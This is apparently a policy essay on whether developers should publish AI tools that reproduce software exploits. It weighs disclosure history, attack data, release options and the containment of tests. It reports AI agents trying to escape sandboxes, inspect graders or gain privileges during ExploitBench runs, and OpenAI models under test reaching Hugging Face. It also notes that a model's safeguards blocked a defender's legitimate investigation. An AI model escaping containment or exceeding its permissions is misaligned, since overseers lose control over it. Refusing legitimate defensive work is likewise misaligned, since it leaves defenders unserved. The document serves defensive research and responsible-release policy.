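The record contains no cases involving academic tools for exploit reproduction. If tools that security professionals publish for legitimate testing are included, ARTEX counts, and so do several others on CISA's list. In the Unit 42 case, the attacker was helped by a finished exploit, not a program for making exploits. Anyone who argues that "published research" does or does not lead to real attacks should say which of these they mean.

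The count of zero offers little reassurance, because investigators mostly could not be expected to notice such misuse. ARTEX is easier to notice because it connects directly to its victims' systems, generates a lot of traffic and sometimes leaves its own name in the records of an attack. A reproduction tool runs on the attacker's computer and never needs to connect to the victim's. The victim sees only the resulting exploit, which may look like one that a person wrote.

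The speed of an attack alone also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI. Moses reports that attackers tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a popular package for building websites, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. They may have written the exploit themselves, had an AI agent write it, or copied a published one.

Investigators learn about attackers' setups largely from the attackers' mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Blackpoint Cyber worked from an exposed directory. Security researchers at Cisco Talos study how criminals use AI by collecting the logs that coding agents leave on a computer. A careful attacker would leave none of this behind, so the public cases come from careless attackers, and nobody knows how many other cases there are.

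Official warnings add little to the public record. The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 about AI-run attacks on government agencies and companies, but it did not identify the agencies or the culprits (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Investigations may still be under way and victims may want privacy, but without these details outsiders cannot check which tools were involved.

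Suppose attackers had used a reproduction tool in 20 separate attacks, and investigators had a one-in-20 chance of identifying it each time. There would be a 36% chance that they missed it in all 20. If the tool were noisy and investigators recognised it half the time, that chance would be about one in a million. These rates are invented, but they show why a lack of reported misuse can be strong evidence against misuse of a tool like ARTEX and weak evidence against misuse of one like CVE-GENIE.

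The uncertainty also weakens the case against release. Misuse may have gone undetected, but that possibility is not evidence that it happened. It might be rare partly because attackers may not need a specialized tool, as the PaperCut attacker's success with a general coding agent suggests. The lack of known cases adds little to the results of the capability tests, so a developer's estimate of marginal uplift should carry more weight than the absence of known victims.

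## Weighing the arguments for and against publication

People were arguing about whether to publish attack tools long before AI could write exploits. One dispute was over full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a vulnerability at once, whether or not a fix exists. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that many practitioners thought full disclosure was essential to alert defenders to dangers. Software makers and response centers such as CERT/CC wanted finders to report privately first. Two well-known releases, SATAN in 1995 and Metasploit in 2003, give some idea of which predictions came true.

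### SATAN and Metasploit

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, on 5 April 1995, free to anyone on the internet. It probed a network from outside and listed the flaws it found, with advice on fixing each one. All of these flaws were already public, but Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that information about them was hard to find and collect, and that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN's critics feared what would happen once everyone had it, much as critics of reproduction tools do now.

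Newspapers expected SATAN to cause a disaster. *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection kept by the tool's developers, includes a comparison with "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses" and a warning that "people could die". According to Brown, Silicon Graphics fired Farmer over the plan to release it, although Farmer described the parting as mutual. Farmer argued that most people would do the right thing with the information and should be able to make informed choices.

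Incident responders were calmer. In *A Look at SATAN*, written for a response team at a US national laboratory, Fisher expected the tool to have a large impact and noted that both administrators and attackers could use it. CERT's advisory *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), based on a pre-release version, gave administrators two days' warning of the release.

Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) observed in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived. Klaus thought attackers would find SATAN unwieldy because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, a web browser and the programming language Perl, and most hackers could not run anything more complicated than a simple script. However, Klaus made a competing scanner and advertised a new version of it in the same message. Klaus's observation refutes the prediction of an immediate catastrophe, but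 two days was too short a time to rule out a slower rise in break-ins. Klaus asked whether CERT had seen such a rise.

The evidence that publication has benefits is no better. In *Network security*, Grimes (2005) introduced an interview with Farmer by recalling that few administrators thought about network security before SATAN. Grimes was writing ten years later, and the internet was growing so fast in 1995 that administrators might have become concerned about security without SATAN.

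SATAN is also an imperfect precedent because, as *What SATAN Is* (1995) explains, it reported problems "without actually exploiting them". Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a closer match. This framework lets users choose a ready-made exploit and aim it at a target. Happe and colleagues treat it as a standard tool for professional testers, so the prediction that defenders would find it useful was correct. They also point out that it gave many more people access to exploits. Its popularity with professionals does not show how much attackers gained.

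### What happens to attacks after publication

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that became public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws whose finders had first told the software maker or a security company. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms, but they also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same under both methods.

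Because attacks ended earlier under full disclosure, Mitra and Ransbotham infer that it also speeds up countermeasures, since attackers give up on a method once it stops working. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. The inference is plausible, but attackers might also move on because a newer flaw is more attractive. The study is also limited because alerts record attempted attacks, not successful ones, and because the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed from the start. In addition, the study compares ways of disclosing a flaw, and disclosure need not include a working exploit.

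They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when finders reported many flaws, perhaps because security staff were busy. This result may matter more now than in 2015. The monthly number of serious CVEs is more than three times the old record, so staff are probably busier than ever.

The seventh report in Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* series studies exploit code using almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020 and patching data from nearly 500 organizations. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when it appeared afterward. Organizations also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days instead of 53. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organizations.

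The report overstates its case when it concludes that early publication helps attackers more than defenders, and that it has ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. The analysts tested three hypotheses, but not whether attackers and exploit writers are drawn to the same flaws. They also measured repair time from the CVE's publication, so the ten-day delay may only mean that some organizations had no patch to install yet. Kenna Security, which commissioned the research, sells software for deciding what to patch first.

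The 98-day figure also has little bearing on a tool that works from the patch, since such a tool cannot produce an exploit before the patch exists. The comparison of flaws with and without public code is more relevant. *From Disclosure to Exploitation* (Al Alsadi, 2025), a dissertation on flaws in connected devices such as cameras and home routers, has data that allow a similar comparison. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two works.

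| Flaws covered | Share attacked, with a public exploit or PoC | Share attacked, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Kenna Security: CVEs from 2017 to 2020 | 20% | 2.6% |
| Al Alsadi: 23,373 flaws in connected devices | 19% | 3% |

Flaws with public code were thus six to eight times as likely to be attacked. However, flaws without public code are so much more common that they still made up most of the flaws attackers used, about 65% in Kenna Security's data and 80% in Al Alsadi's.

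Al Alsadi concludes that PoCs are not the main factor in attackers' choices and that most attackers seem to write their own exploits or get them elsewhere. The dissertation counted only PoCs in one database, Exploit-DB, so some of the 80% may have had code on GitHub or in Metasploit. PoCs may lead to attacks, but Al Alsadi points out that attacks may also prompt researchers to write PoCs. Separating these effects would take something like an experiment that published a random selection of exploits, which none of these studies had.

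All three studies also cover a time when people wrote exploits one at a time. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that only about 4% of 75,807 vulnerabilities had public exploit code within a year. Where code did appear, the median delay was two days and the mean was 91, so a few exploits came out very late. The study did not measure whether anyone used the code in attacks.

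CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of the entries in its test. This figure is not directly comparable with the older studies' figure, because CVE-GENIE's test covered only open-source software and some of its PoCs merely stop a program. Still, the gap is large enough that the older studies may be a poor guide. We can use them to estimate roughly what happens when one more exploit becomes public, but a published tool could make thousands.

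### Arguments for release

Developers who want to publish a tool often say that attackers already have the means. There is good evidence for this. The PaperCut attacker needed only a general coding agent and about four hours, and GLM 5.3 can attack a complete browser. The best reply is that attackers differ widely in ability. Skilled intruders in 1995 could already find the flaws on SATAN's list, and its critics were worried about less skilled ones. The argument therefore works only if a less capable attacker could get similar results from a model that anyone can download. For TxRay and Cve2PoC, the published comparisons found a large difference between the tool and a simpler agent, so their developers could not rely on this argument without testing newer models.

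A related argument for publication is that the flaws are already public, so reproducing them reveals nothing new. But Householder and colleagues found that most public flaws have no public exploit, and the tool creates one, often without a published PoC to work from. The argument is strongest for the few flaws that already have a public exploit, because a second one adds little.

Defenders also need working tests. Opponents of publication reply that defenders only need access to the tool, which can stay private. This is convincing for a large company that can pass an identity check, but less so for a small organization. Happe and colleagues note that AI agents could provide security testing to many organizations that cannot afford it today.

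Controls can also block the defenders they are meant to help, even during an emergency. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with an Anthropic model. According to Happe and colleagues, the model's safeguards blocked the work, and Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead.

The scientific argument for publication is that other researchers cannot check a result without the code. Wang and colleagues could not compare TxRay with APE and STING on recent attacks because the code was private. The audit in *From Runnable to Verifiable* was possible only because the auditors had the PoCs to run.

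But most of this checking does not require public release. An outside team could audit the code under an agreement, or the developers could publish only the PoCs for flaws that hardly any system still has. Publishing the code does not guarantee reproducibility either, because the result also depends on a model that its provider may change or withdraw. Happe and colleagues recommend naming the exact version and testing at least two models, which helps readers separate the tool's contribution from the model's.

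Finally, secrecy favours the well-funded. A spy agency or a large security company can build its own tool, while a university group or a small maintainer may have to do without. Happe and colleagues worry that gatekeepers, most of them American or Chinese companies, could restrict access unfairly. This is a serious objection to keeping tools private, but publishing them also has unequal effects. In their article for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated parts of society may suffer more from disclosure decisions. For example, a published tool might help a small security firm but only expose a clinic with no security staff to new attackers.

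### Arguments against release

Automation removes the need for skill, which is probably the main reason to treat these tools differently from SATAN. Klaus expected many would-be attackers to fail at installing Perl, and an AI agent can install it for them. Happe and colleagues add that people who learn security over a long time also absorb its ethics, while someone who only instructs an agent may learn neither the ethics nor how to judge the output.

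Supporters of publication reply that general agents have already removed much of the need for skill, and that the published tools still take some effort to set up. Neither side has tests on beginners to support its case. Agents have improved quickly at installing software, so it would be unwise to rely on difficult installation as a safeguard.

Another objection is that many systems stay unpatched for a long time. In Kenna Security's data, organizations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Attackers take advantage of such delays. In more than 17,000 samples of malware for connected devices, Al Alsadi found that the average flaw was first exploited 29 months after its disclosure. A developer who waits a few months for patches may therefore still publish before attacks on some devices begin.

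Supporters of release can answer that these systems are in danger anyway, and that a working exploit persuades owners to act. One exploit developer told Al Alsadi that PoCs show people that a risk is real and motivate them to reduce it. The evidence for this is mixed. Mitra and Ransbotham believe that full disclosure speeds up countermeasures, but Kenna Security found no sign that early exploit code speeds up repairs. Even a motivated owner cannot patch a camera whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

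A third concern is that a tool improves whenever someone connects it to a better model. Happe and Cito saw this with their penetration-testing agent, cochise, which became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models that appeared around November 2025. Its developers could not have measured that ability at release. Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Happe and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool whose restrictions work well until someone swaps in a stronger model that gets around them.

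The model also improves without the tool, which weakens this argument. If a newer model can do almost everything alone, the tool becomes more capable but adds less. A tool that also gathers evidence, such as TxRay, might instead keep benefiting from better models while still improving their results. A developer can partly test this by running the tool with an older and a newer model and comparing each result with that of the same model alone.

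The last major objection is that nobody can take a release back, whereas a developer who keeps a tool private can still publish it later. ARTEX was withdrawn, but far too late to contain it. Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of connected devices in 2016, and Al Alsadi recounts that other people produced many variants after its source code became public.

Because publication is irreversible, it makes sense to collect more information first, but that does not rule out publishing. Defenders go without the tool in the meantime, and private sharing is not completely safe. One of the 16 exploit developers whom Al Alsadi interviewed had helped to build a complete exploit and report it through a responsible disclosure channel, but it still reached the wrong people and affected many companies. Sharing a tool privately instead of publishing it therefore often reduces the chance of a public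 release without eliminating it.

### When publication should help defence more

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model in which a software maker knows about a flaw and a public body decides how long to keep it secret. The maker bears the cost of writing a patch but only part of the harm to its customers, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A shorter period of secrecy pushes it to patch sooner, but increases the risk that the flaw is disclosed before a patch exists. The best deadline balances these two effects.

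Nizovtsev and Thursby reach a related result in *To Disclose or Not?*, which models the people who find flaws as players in a game. They show that immediate public disclosure can be rational for people who only want to minimize their own losses, and that under some conditions it also benefits society. Publishing a flaw therefore does not by itself show that someone is reckless or seeking attention.

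Neither model applies easily to reproduction tools. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, disclosure helps mainly by pressuring the vendor to release a fix sooner. A tool that starts from a published fix cannot have that effect. The remaining delay is in users installing the fix, and they may be unable to do that any faster. The argument about pressure is stronger for tools that need only a CVE entry, since some entries appear before a fix does. It is also stronger when blockchain projects have copied flawed code and not yet changed it.

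*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks more broadly when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether publication helps defenders find a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication has often favoured defenders in software security, because a patch can remove the flaw and spread quickly, but they warn against assuming the same for AI research.

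Reproduction tools fall between software vulnerabilities and AI research. Each exploit they produce concerns a software flaw, often one with a patch, but no patch can neutralize the tool itself. The case for publication also depends on the target. Firefox updates itself, so a patch reaches most users within weeks, whereas a hospital scanner may have a patch that nobody is allowed to install yet. The same tool might therefore help defenders more with Firefox and attackers more with the scanner.

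### An illustration: days of exposure

How much a published tool adds to users' exposure depends on what attackers would have done without it. Exposure is the number of days between the first usable exploit and the day users are protected. If the tool yields an exploit 0.5 days after a fix becomes public, and users are protected 11 days after the fix, exposure with the tool is 10.5 days.

If attackers would need 30 days without the tool, everyone would be safe before they finished and there would be no exposure, so releasing the tool adds the full 10.5 days. If they would need only one day, exposure would already be ten days, and the release adds half a day.

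The numbers are invented, but they have some basis. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch forces a restart on day 11, and Mythos Preview took about half a day to produce eight Firefox exploits. These figures come from different products, so the result is not an estimate for either. Thirty days is similar to the times in older records of human work, and one day is a cautious figure for an attacker with a good agent. The PaperCut attacker was faster than the hypothetical tool, so the tool would not have helped in that case.

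Changing the day of protection gives the following results.

| Users are protected on | Days added if attackers would need 30 | Days added if attackers would need 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Day 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Day 163 (the Lanternbox hospital) | 29.5 | 0.5 |

Releasing the tool harms the hospital most when attackers would otherwise be slow, because it gives them a working exploit almost a month earlier. When attackers are already fast, the tool adds only half a day to the hospital's exposure, which would be 162 days without it.

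News of the tool could offset the added exposure by persuading users to install fixes sooner. If attackers would have needed one day without the tool, users would have to patch only half a day sooner, on day 10.5 instead of day 11, to be no worse off than before. If attackers would have needed 30 days, users would have to patch by day 0.5, which is unrealistic for most organizations.

Faster patching can also reduce exposure much more than withholding the tool. If attackers need one day to reproduce an exploit without the tool, withholding it reduces exposure from 10.5 days to 10. Patching on day 3 instead of day 11 reduces exposure from 10.5 days to 2.5, even if the tool is public. This favors putting effort into updates, though a tool's developer usually cannot make other people install them.

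The calculation leaves out the number of attackers. If one group would have had an exploit on day 1, a public tool might give it to a hundred more groups on day 0.5. Exposure would rise by only half a day, but many more organizations could come under attack. Kenna Security found that flaws with public code affect six times as many organizations, which suggests the concern is real, even if public code explains only part of the difference. A developer should estimate how many people could use the tool as well as how quickly it works.

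### Two proposals from 2026

Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, although defenders may benefit later. They start from the limits of older tools. A network scanner could damage equipment in a power plant, but few people could get near the equipment. Metasploit gave exploits to many more people, but its developers chose the exploits and its users chose the targets. An AI agent is less predictable, can do more than its developer intended, and can be used by people with little training. The researchers argue that when only one of these factors changes, limits on the others can compensate, but agents change all three at once.

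They add that attacking takes less effort than defending. An AI model can write a false vulnerability report in seconds, but a maintainer may need hours to reject it. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of valid reports fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025, and the project stopped paying rewards.

Some evidence, however, counts against Happe and colleagues' forecast of a short-term gain for attackers. The quality of AI-assisted reports to curl later improved so much that its maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. Happe and colleagues also cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Both examples show more work for maintainers, but also that defenders are finding and removing flaws faster than before. Yet a reproduction tool could use any published fix as a starting point. The forecast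 is reasonable, but the paper does not measure whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

The argument from Happe and colleagues also fits some tools better than others. TxRay stops when it has a PoC. A new model can still make it more capable, and unskilled people may be able to run it, but it does not choose victims or move through their networks, so one of the three limits partly remains. ARTEX carries out whole attacks, which is much closer to what Happe and colleagues describe.

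Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, start from a similar fear and recommend building more capable offensive agents. They expect AI-driven attacks whatever defenders do, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The attacker's agent doesn't have to be very reliable either, because a few successes among thousands of targets can be profitable if each attempt costs little. They argue that defenders should therefore train agents that attack as well as a real adversary would, to find and fix weaknesses first.

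Zhuo and colleagues propose testing each version of these agents and restricting it according to its measured ability. The agents would work only in audited, isolated copies of real systems, with a log of every action. Their findings would help train separate defensive agents that detect and repair flaws, and only the defensive agents would go to the public.

Zhuo and colleagues also answer the objection that criminals may be slow to adopt unreliable AI agents, arguing that attackers have often adopted imperfect tools once those tools became cheap enough. The PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent, both from the second half of 2026, support this argument.

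The containment proposal is weaker. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once models are widely available, and that even restricted models can leak. The same could happen to the powerful agents they want to build. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI models under test reached Hugging Face. Keeping an agent in an audited environment lowers the risk, but building a stronger agent makes a mistake more harmful.

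Offensive and defensive output are also hard to separate. Zhuo and colleagues would turn the agents' discoveries into patches and regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not returned. But a regression test for a crash may contain the input that causes it. The test then also works as a PoC, and publishing it can help an attacker.

The two papers disagree about how much offensive research to do, but much less about release. Happe and colleagues want defence to be the explicit aim of research, while Zhuo and colleagues want the attacking parts to be as strong as possible. Both would keep the attacking parts behind access controls, and neither paper supports posting the strongest available agent on GitHub.

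Happe and colleagues would withhold a tool if it made malicious use easier by significantly more than it helped defence, while Zhuo and colleagues would set restrictions by measured ability. A reproduction tool with almost no marginal uplift, meaning that it adds little to what a general model can already do, could be published under the first criterion. It might still be restricted under the second if a strong model made the combination dangerous, even though an attacker could use that model without the tool. Uplift is the better measure for deciding whether to publish the tool, because withholding it would not take the model away from anyone.

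## Choosing what to release and to whom

A developer who has estimated a tool's uplift still has to decide which parts of it to publish. These include the program that runs the agents, the prompts (the agents' written instructions), the test environments, the PoCs, the checkers and the logs. Each part helps defenders and attackers to a different degree, so the developer can publish some and keep others private. Logs need as much care as PoCs, because the log of a successful run usually contains the PoC and the steps that led to it.

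The options below go from the most open to the most closed.

### Everything

Publishing everything lets other researchers rerun the tool, check its successes and find its mistakes. Ullah and colleagues chose this option and kept to it in the November 2026 conference version of their paper. Anyone can download CVE-GENIE's source code and, for each of the 428 flaws it reproduced, the final exploit, the verifier, the intermediate files and the agents' logs. The download includes a web application for browsing the runs, so finding an exploit takes much less effort than producing one.

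Lotfi and colleagues did much the same in 2025. They published their pipeline, the exploits it had generated and the files from all their experiments, including the failed ones. In a short ethics paragraph, they explain that they studied only known flaws, ran everything in isolated containers on their own equipment and never interacted with outside systems. These precautions protected other people during the experiments but have no effect on what a stranger does with the published exploits.

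Files from failed runs may be unsafe to publish. CVE-GENIE rejected some PoCs that worked, so a developer who uses the tool's results to decide which files to release may publish working PoCs by accident.

*ExploitBench* is almost as open. Its code, test containers and transcripts of every run with a publicly available model are public. It leaves out the transcripts of Mythos Preview, by far the most successful model, perhaps only because that model was not public at the time. Google offers $10,000 for the first exploit of each tested flaw that works against the deployed version of V8, so the missing transcripts could have been valuable to many people. Leaving them out held back the most dangerous material while still making the test public.

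The risk of a full release falls mainly on people who still run the vulnerable versions, and they have no say in the decision. If the developer has underestimated how much the tool helps attackers, withdrawing it will probably come too late, as it did with ARTEX.

### Code without exploits

A developer can publish the program but hold back the finished PoCs. This provides no ready-made exploits to an attacker like the one in Unit 42's case, whose AI agent searched GitHub for them. But it also makes the results harder to check, and people who build test sets have to produce the PoCs again.

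Holding back the PoCs gives weak protection when the program that produces them is available and cheap to run. At CVE-GENIE's average cost of $2.77 per entry, rerunning it on all 841 entries would cost about $2,300, and an attacker who wanted one particular exploit would pay a few dollars. Withholding the PoCs would therefore stop only people who could not install the tool. It would give more protection in the case of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, which cost about $1,000 each after a great deal of preparation.

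Publishing PoCs but not the program that generates them may often be safer than the reverse. Su and colleagues gave the DeFiHackLabs community 33 PoCs within two days, all for attacks that had already happened. A fixed set of PoCs becomes less dangerous as people fix or abandon the vulnerable systems, whereas a program keeps producing new PoCs. The advantage is smaller if other projects have copied the flawed code.

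A third option is to publish a test without the answers. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, studied a defence against AI attackers and built 20 new tasks from known flaws in web applications. They released the tasks, the software that runs them and the results of each run, but do not list working exploits among the released material. Each task still contains a vulnerable application and an automatic grader that detects eight kinds of damage, such as stolen files or a takeover of the administrator's account. An attacker could use the grader's feedback to improve an agent.

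### Results and detection rules only

A developer can also publish only what the tool achieved, together with rules for detecting the attacks. Neither the tool nor its exploits reach attackers, but outsiders have to trust the reported numbers.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues withheld their prompts from an early paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which reported that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of 15 known flaws. That made sense while good prompts were scarce, but the protection weakened as models improved. Two years later, Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in V8 with no special support. A developer who wants to withhold prompts today should first check whether the newest models need them.

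Results can also help attackers choose their targets. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) introduces ExploitTotal, a service that publishes free verdicts on whether AI can turn a given flaw into an attack. The company gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model produced at least a crash for more than 200 of them, and the median cost was $25.42.

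A positive verdict can help defenders decide what to patch first, but it can also help attackers avoid paying for failed attempts, which made up most of GPT-5.5's cost per exploit in ExploitGym. The developer could reduce the benefit to attackers by publishing only totals for each type of flaw, although defenders would then lose the advice about individual flaws.

Detection rules don't help a maintainer test a fix. A developer who releases them instead of the PoC could offer to run the PoC on the maintainer's new version and report the result.

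### Release after a delay

Delaying the release of details gives maintainers and users time to act first. Zha and Wang (2026) did this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which covers attacks that spread from one AI agent to another. Before publishing, they notified the maintainers of all three affected products, which they call Frameworks A, B and C. The paper describes the type of flaw, the method of analysis, the overall results and a defence. Zha and Wang are withholding the products' names, the vulnerable versions and the attack scripts until mitigations are available or an agreed date arrives.

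In the meantime, other researchers cannot repeat the experiments, and a company that uses Framework B cannot tell from the paper that it is affected. Somebody may also work out which product is meant, or the agreed date may arrive before a mitigation is ready. The original researchers may move to other projects and never publish the rest.

Zha and Wang's work concerns attacks on AI agents rather than exploit reproduction, but other developers could copy the arrangement. It suits a PoC better than a program that reproduces exploits, because people can run the program on the latest fixes whenever it is released. Delaying a program is still useful if the developers use the time to test newer models or give defenders early access.

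### Gated access

With gated access, a developer gives the tool or its output only to people who pass a check. ExploitTotal restricts downloads of its PoCs to "verified defenders", who can run an exploit in their own laboratory, test whether their security products detect it, and write detection rules from the traces. Anyday Security does not explain in the announcement how it decides who is a defender, although the value of restricting access depends on that.

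The company reports that 80% of GLM-5.3's working exploits were for flaws with no public exploit, but it does not say how many working exploits there were. If the share is right, a leak would expose attack code that criminals could not simply find elsewhere. Yet Anyday Security, which also sells to defenders, argues that attackers already have the same capability because anyone can run the model. If an exploit costs an attacker only about $25 to produce, the gate protects very little. The gate protects more if attackers also need expensive preparation or many failed attempts, so a developer should measure both before paying for an elaborate one.

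The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the files within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200. Access restrictions that work for a small group may therefore fail for a popular service.

A developer can lower this risk by keeping the PoC private and offering to run it as a service. For example, a hospital could send the developer a copy of its Lanternbox server, and the developer could attack the copy and return the logs. The hospital would learn whether its defences work without holding the exploit. This takes more work for the developer, and the hospital has to trust an outsider with a copy of its system.

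Access requirements also exclude people who should qualify. A large bank can prove that it has a security team, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may have no company, budget or relevant certificate. Maintainers can instead prove that they control the affected project, for example by responding through its official security contact. An access policy should accept this kind of proof and include a way to appeal.

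### Nothing

Keeping everything private leaves the developer free to publish later, but until then defenders and other researchers don't benefit, and nobody outside the team can check its claims. Even if the tool is private, a detailed paper may reveal much of the design, since a reader can ask a coding agent to rebuild the tool from the description. Private tools can also cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they reached Hugging Face.

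It can be hard to tell whether a team has chosen this option. The abstract of the latest version of the TxRay paper, dated 23 February 2026, gives the tool's success rates and describes its PoCs, but it does not announce a release of code or data. That omission does not show that Wang and colleagues decided to withhold anything. A plain statement of which parts are public, which are private and why would be more useful to people who run blockchain projects.

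### What researchers do in practice

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents for penetration testing. In 43% of them, the researchers did not mention whether the tool was available. In 39% they published the code, and in 11% they published attack prompts without the full code. In only 7% did they explain that they were withholding the code or limiting access for security reasons.

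| What the researchers reported | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment, such as an isolated test network | 91% |
| Awareness that the tool could serve attackers | 57% |
| Advice for defenders, including general advice | 31% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 7% |
| A warning that better models could make misuse worse | 4% |

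A measure counted as concrete if it involved reporting new flaws or ways around a model's safeguards to those responsible, restricting access, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Eight papers included such a measure, and in four of them the researchers had withheld the code or restricted access to it. Happe and Cito conclude that precautions usually protect the experiment rather than the public.

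Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, 23% reported a concrete measure to address the risk, compared with 4% of the others. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. Researchers who released code or prompts mentioned dual use more often than those who did not (70% versus 44%). Releasing this material may make researchers think about misuse, or these researchers may only expect reviewers to ask about it.

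The audit has several limits. It measures only what researchers reported, so it could miss a team that kept its code private for safety without saying so. When Happe and Cito assumed that private code had been withheld for safety and also counted general advice, the share of papers with some measure against misuse rose to 70%. One person did most of the scoring, although two AI models scored the papers separately and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. At least one of the 54 papers is Happe and Cito's own.

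The audit also excludes benchmarks and tools that only generate exploits, so its percentages do not cover tools like CVE-GENIE and TxRay. The tools it does cover carry out more of an attack, and one would expect researchers to take more care over releasing them. That makes the 15% more worrying, but the figure for reproduction tools may differ.

### What security conferences require

Researchers who want to publish at a leading security conference now have to address some of these questions. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. All six conferences can reject a paper that handles ethics badly.

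| Conference | Always required | Required or encouraged in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | An ethics section, an analysis of who is affected, a weighing of benefits and harms, and mitigations | Discussion of dual use, ethics-board review, coordinated disclosure |
| IEEE S&P | An ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms, mitigations, ethics-board review, coordinated disclosure |
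| NDSS | A weighing of benefits and harms | An ethics section, mitigations, ethics-board review, coordinated disclosure |
| IEEE EuroS&P | A weighing of benefits and harms | None listed |
| ACM CCS | None | All seven items that USENIX Security lists |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None | None listed |

USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must explain who could gain or lose from the work, weigh the harms and state why they decided to go ahead. If they cannot prevent a harm, they must list it as unmitigated. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules when a paper raises ethical questions. NDSS requires authors to consider the consequences of both conducting and publishing the research. The rules at EuroS&P and AsiaCCS are only a sentence or two long, so authors have to work out for themselves what reviewers expect.

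No conference on the list requires every author to discuss dual use. An ethics board may also have little to do with a reproduction tool, because these boards mainly protect research participants. A test on the researchers' own computers involves no participants, even if the published tool later endangers hospitals.

Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, so the audit cannot show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, since a team can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. They would rather ask which concrete steps prevent harm and what remaining harm the researchers accept. These questions are harder to answer with general remarks, and reviewers could use them without waiting for new rules.

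### Keeping tests contained

Almost every team in the audit protected its experiment in some way, but only a third described two or more independent protections. Relying on a single protection is a poor choice because the agent's task is to break through protections.

Roh and colleagues tested their defence against ARTEX, which criminals and spies were already using, so they had good reason to be careful. They ran ARTEX on internal networks whose only outside connection was to the AI model's provider. Before each group of runs, they confirmed with four checks that the agent could not get out. They also switched off its tools for searching and reading the web.

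After the runs, a program searched the records for five kinds of cheating, including attempts to reach websites that contain exploits or to read files from another run. The researchers then examined the suspicious cases. Even so, an agent that had broken into the target could see the names of some containers. This probably endangered nobody outside, but it shows that careful researchers can overlook a gap.

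*ExploitBench* reports 21 serious findings from a review of 615 runs under such conditions. In 19, an agent tried to inspect the grading system or gain more privileges, and in the other two it tried to write files outside its permitted folder. The barriers stopped all 21 attempts. At that rate, a team that runs its tool a few hundred times should expect some attempts to cross a boundary.

A team should test the barriers before the first run, limit network access to what the model needs, and read the logs afterward. If an agent can reach the public internet, Happe and Cito recommend involving an ethics board even when the owner of the intended target has agreed to the test, because the agent could attack someone else's system by mistake. Four of the audited teams had contacted a practice system over the internet without reporting an ethics review.

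### A checklist for release

The following questions adapt Happe and Cito's checklist to reproduction tools. The developer should answer them for each part of the tool, because the answers may differ between a PoC and the program.

1. Could an agent under test reach anything outside the test environment, and how did the team check?
2. Who benefits from the release and who could suffer, including people who run the software but will never hear of the tool?
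3. Which harms remain after all precautions, and why is publication still justified?
4. How would a stronger model change these answers?
5. What can defenders do about the tool on the day it comes out?

The answer to the first question needs evidence from the actual tests. Besides saying that the tests ran in a sandbox, it needs to state what the sandbox could connect to and whether anyone looked for escapes.

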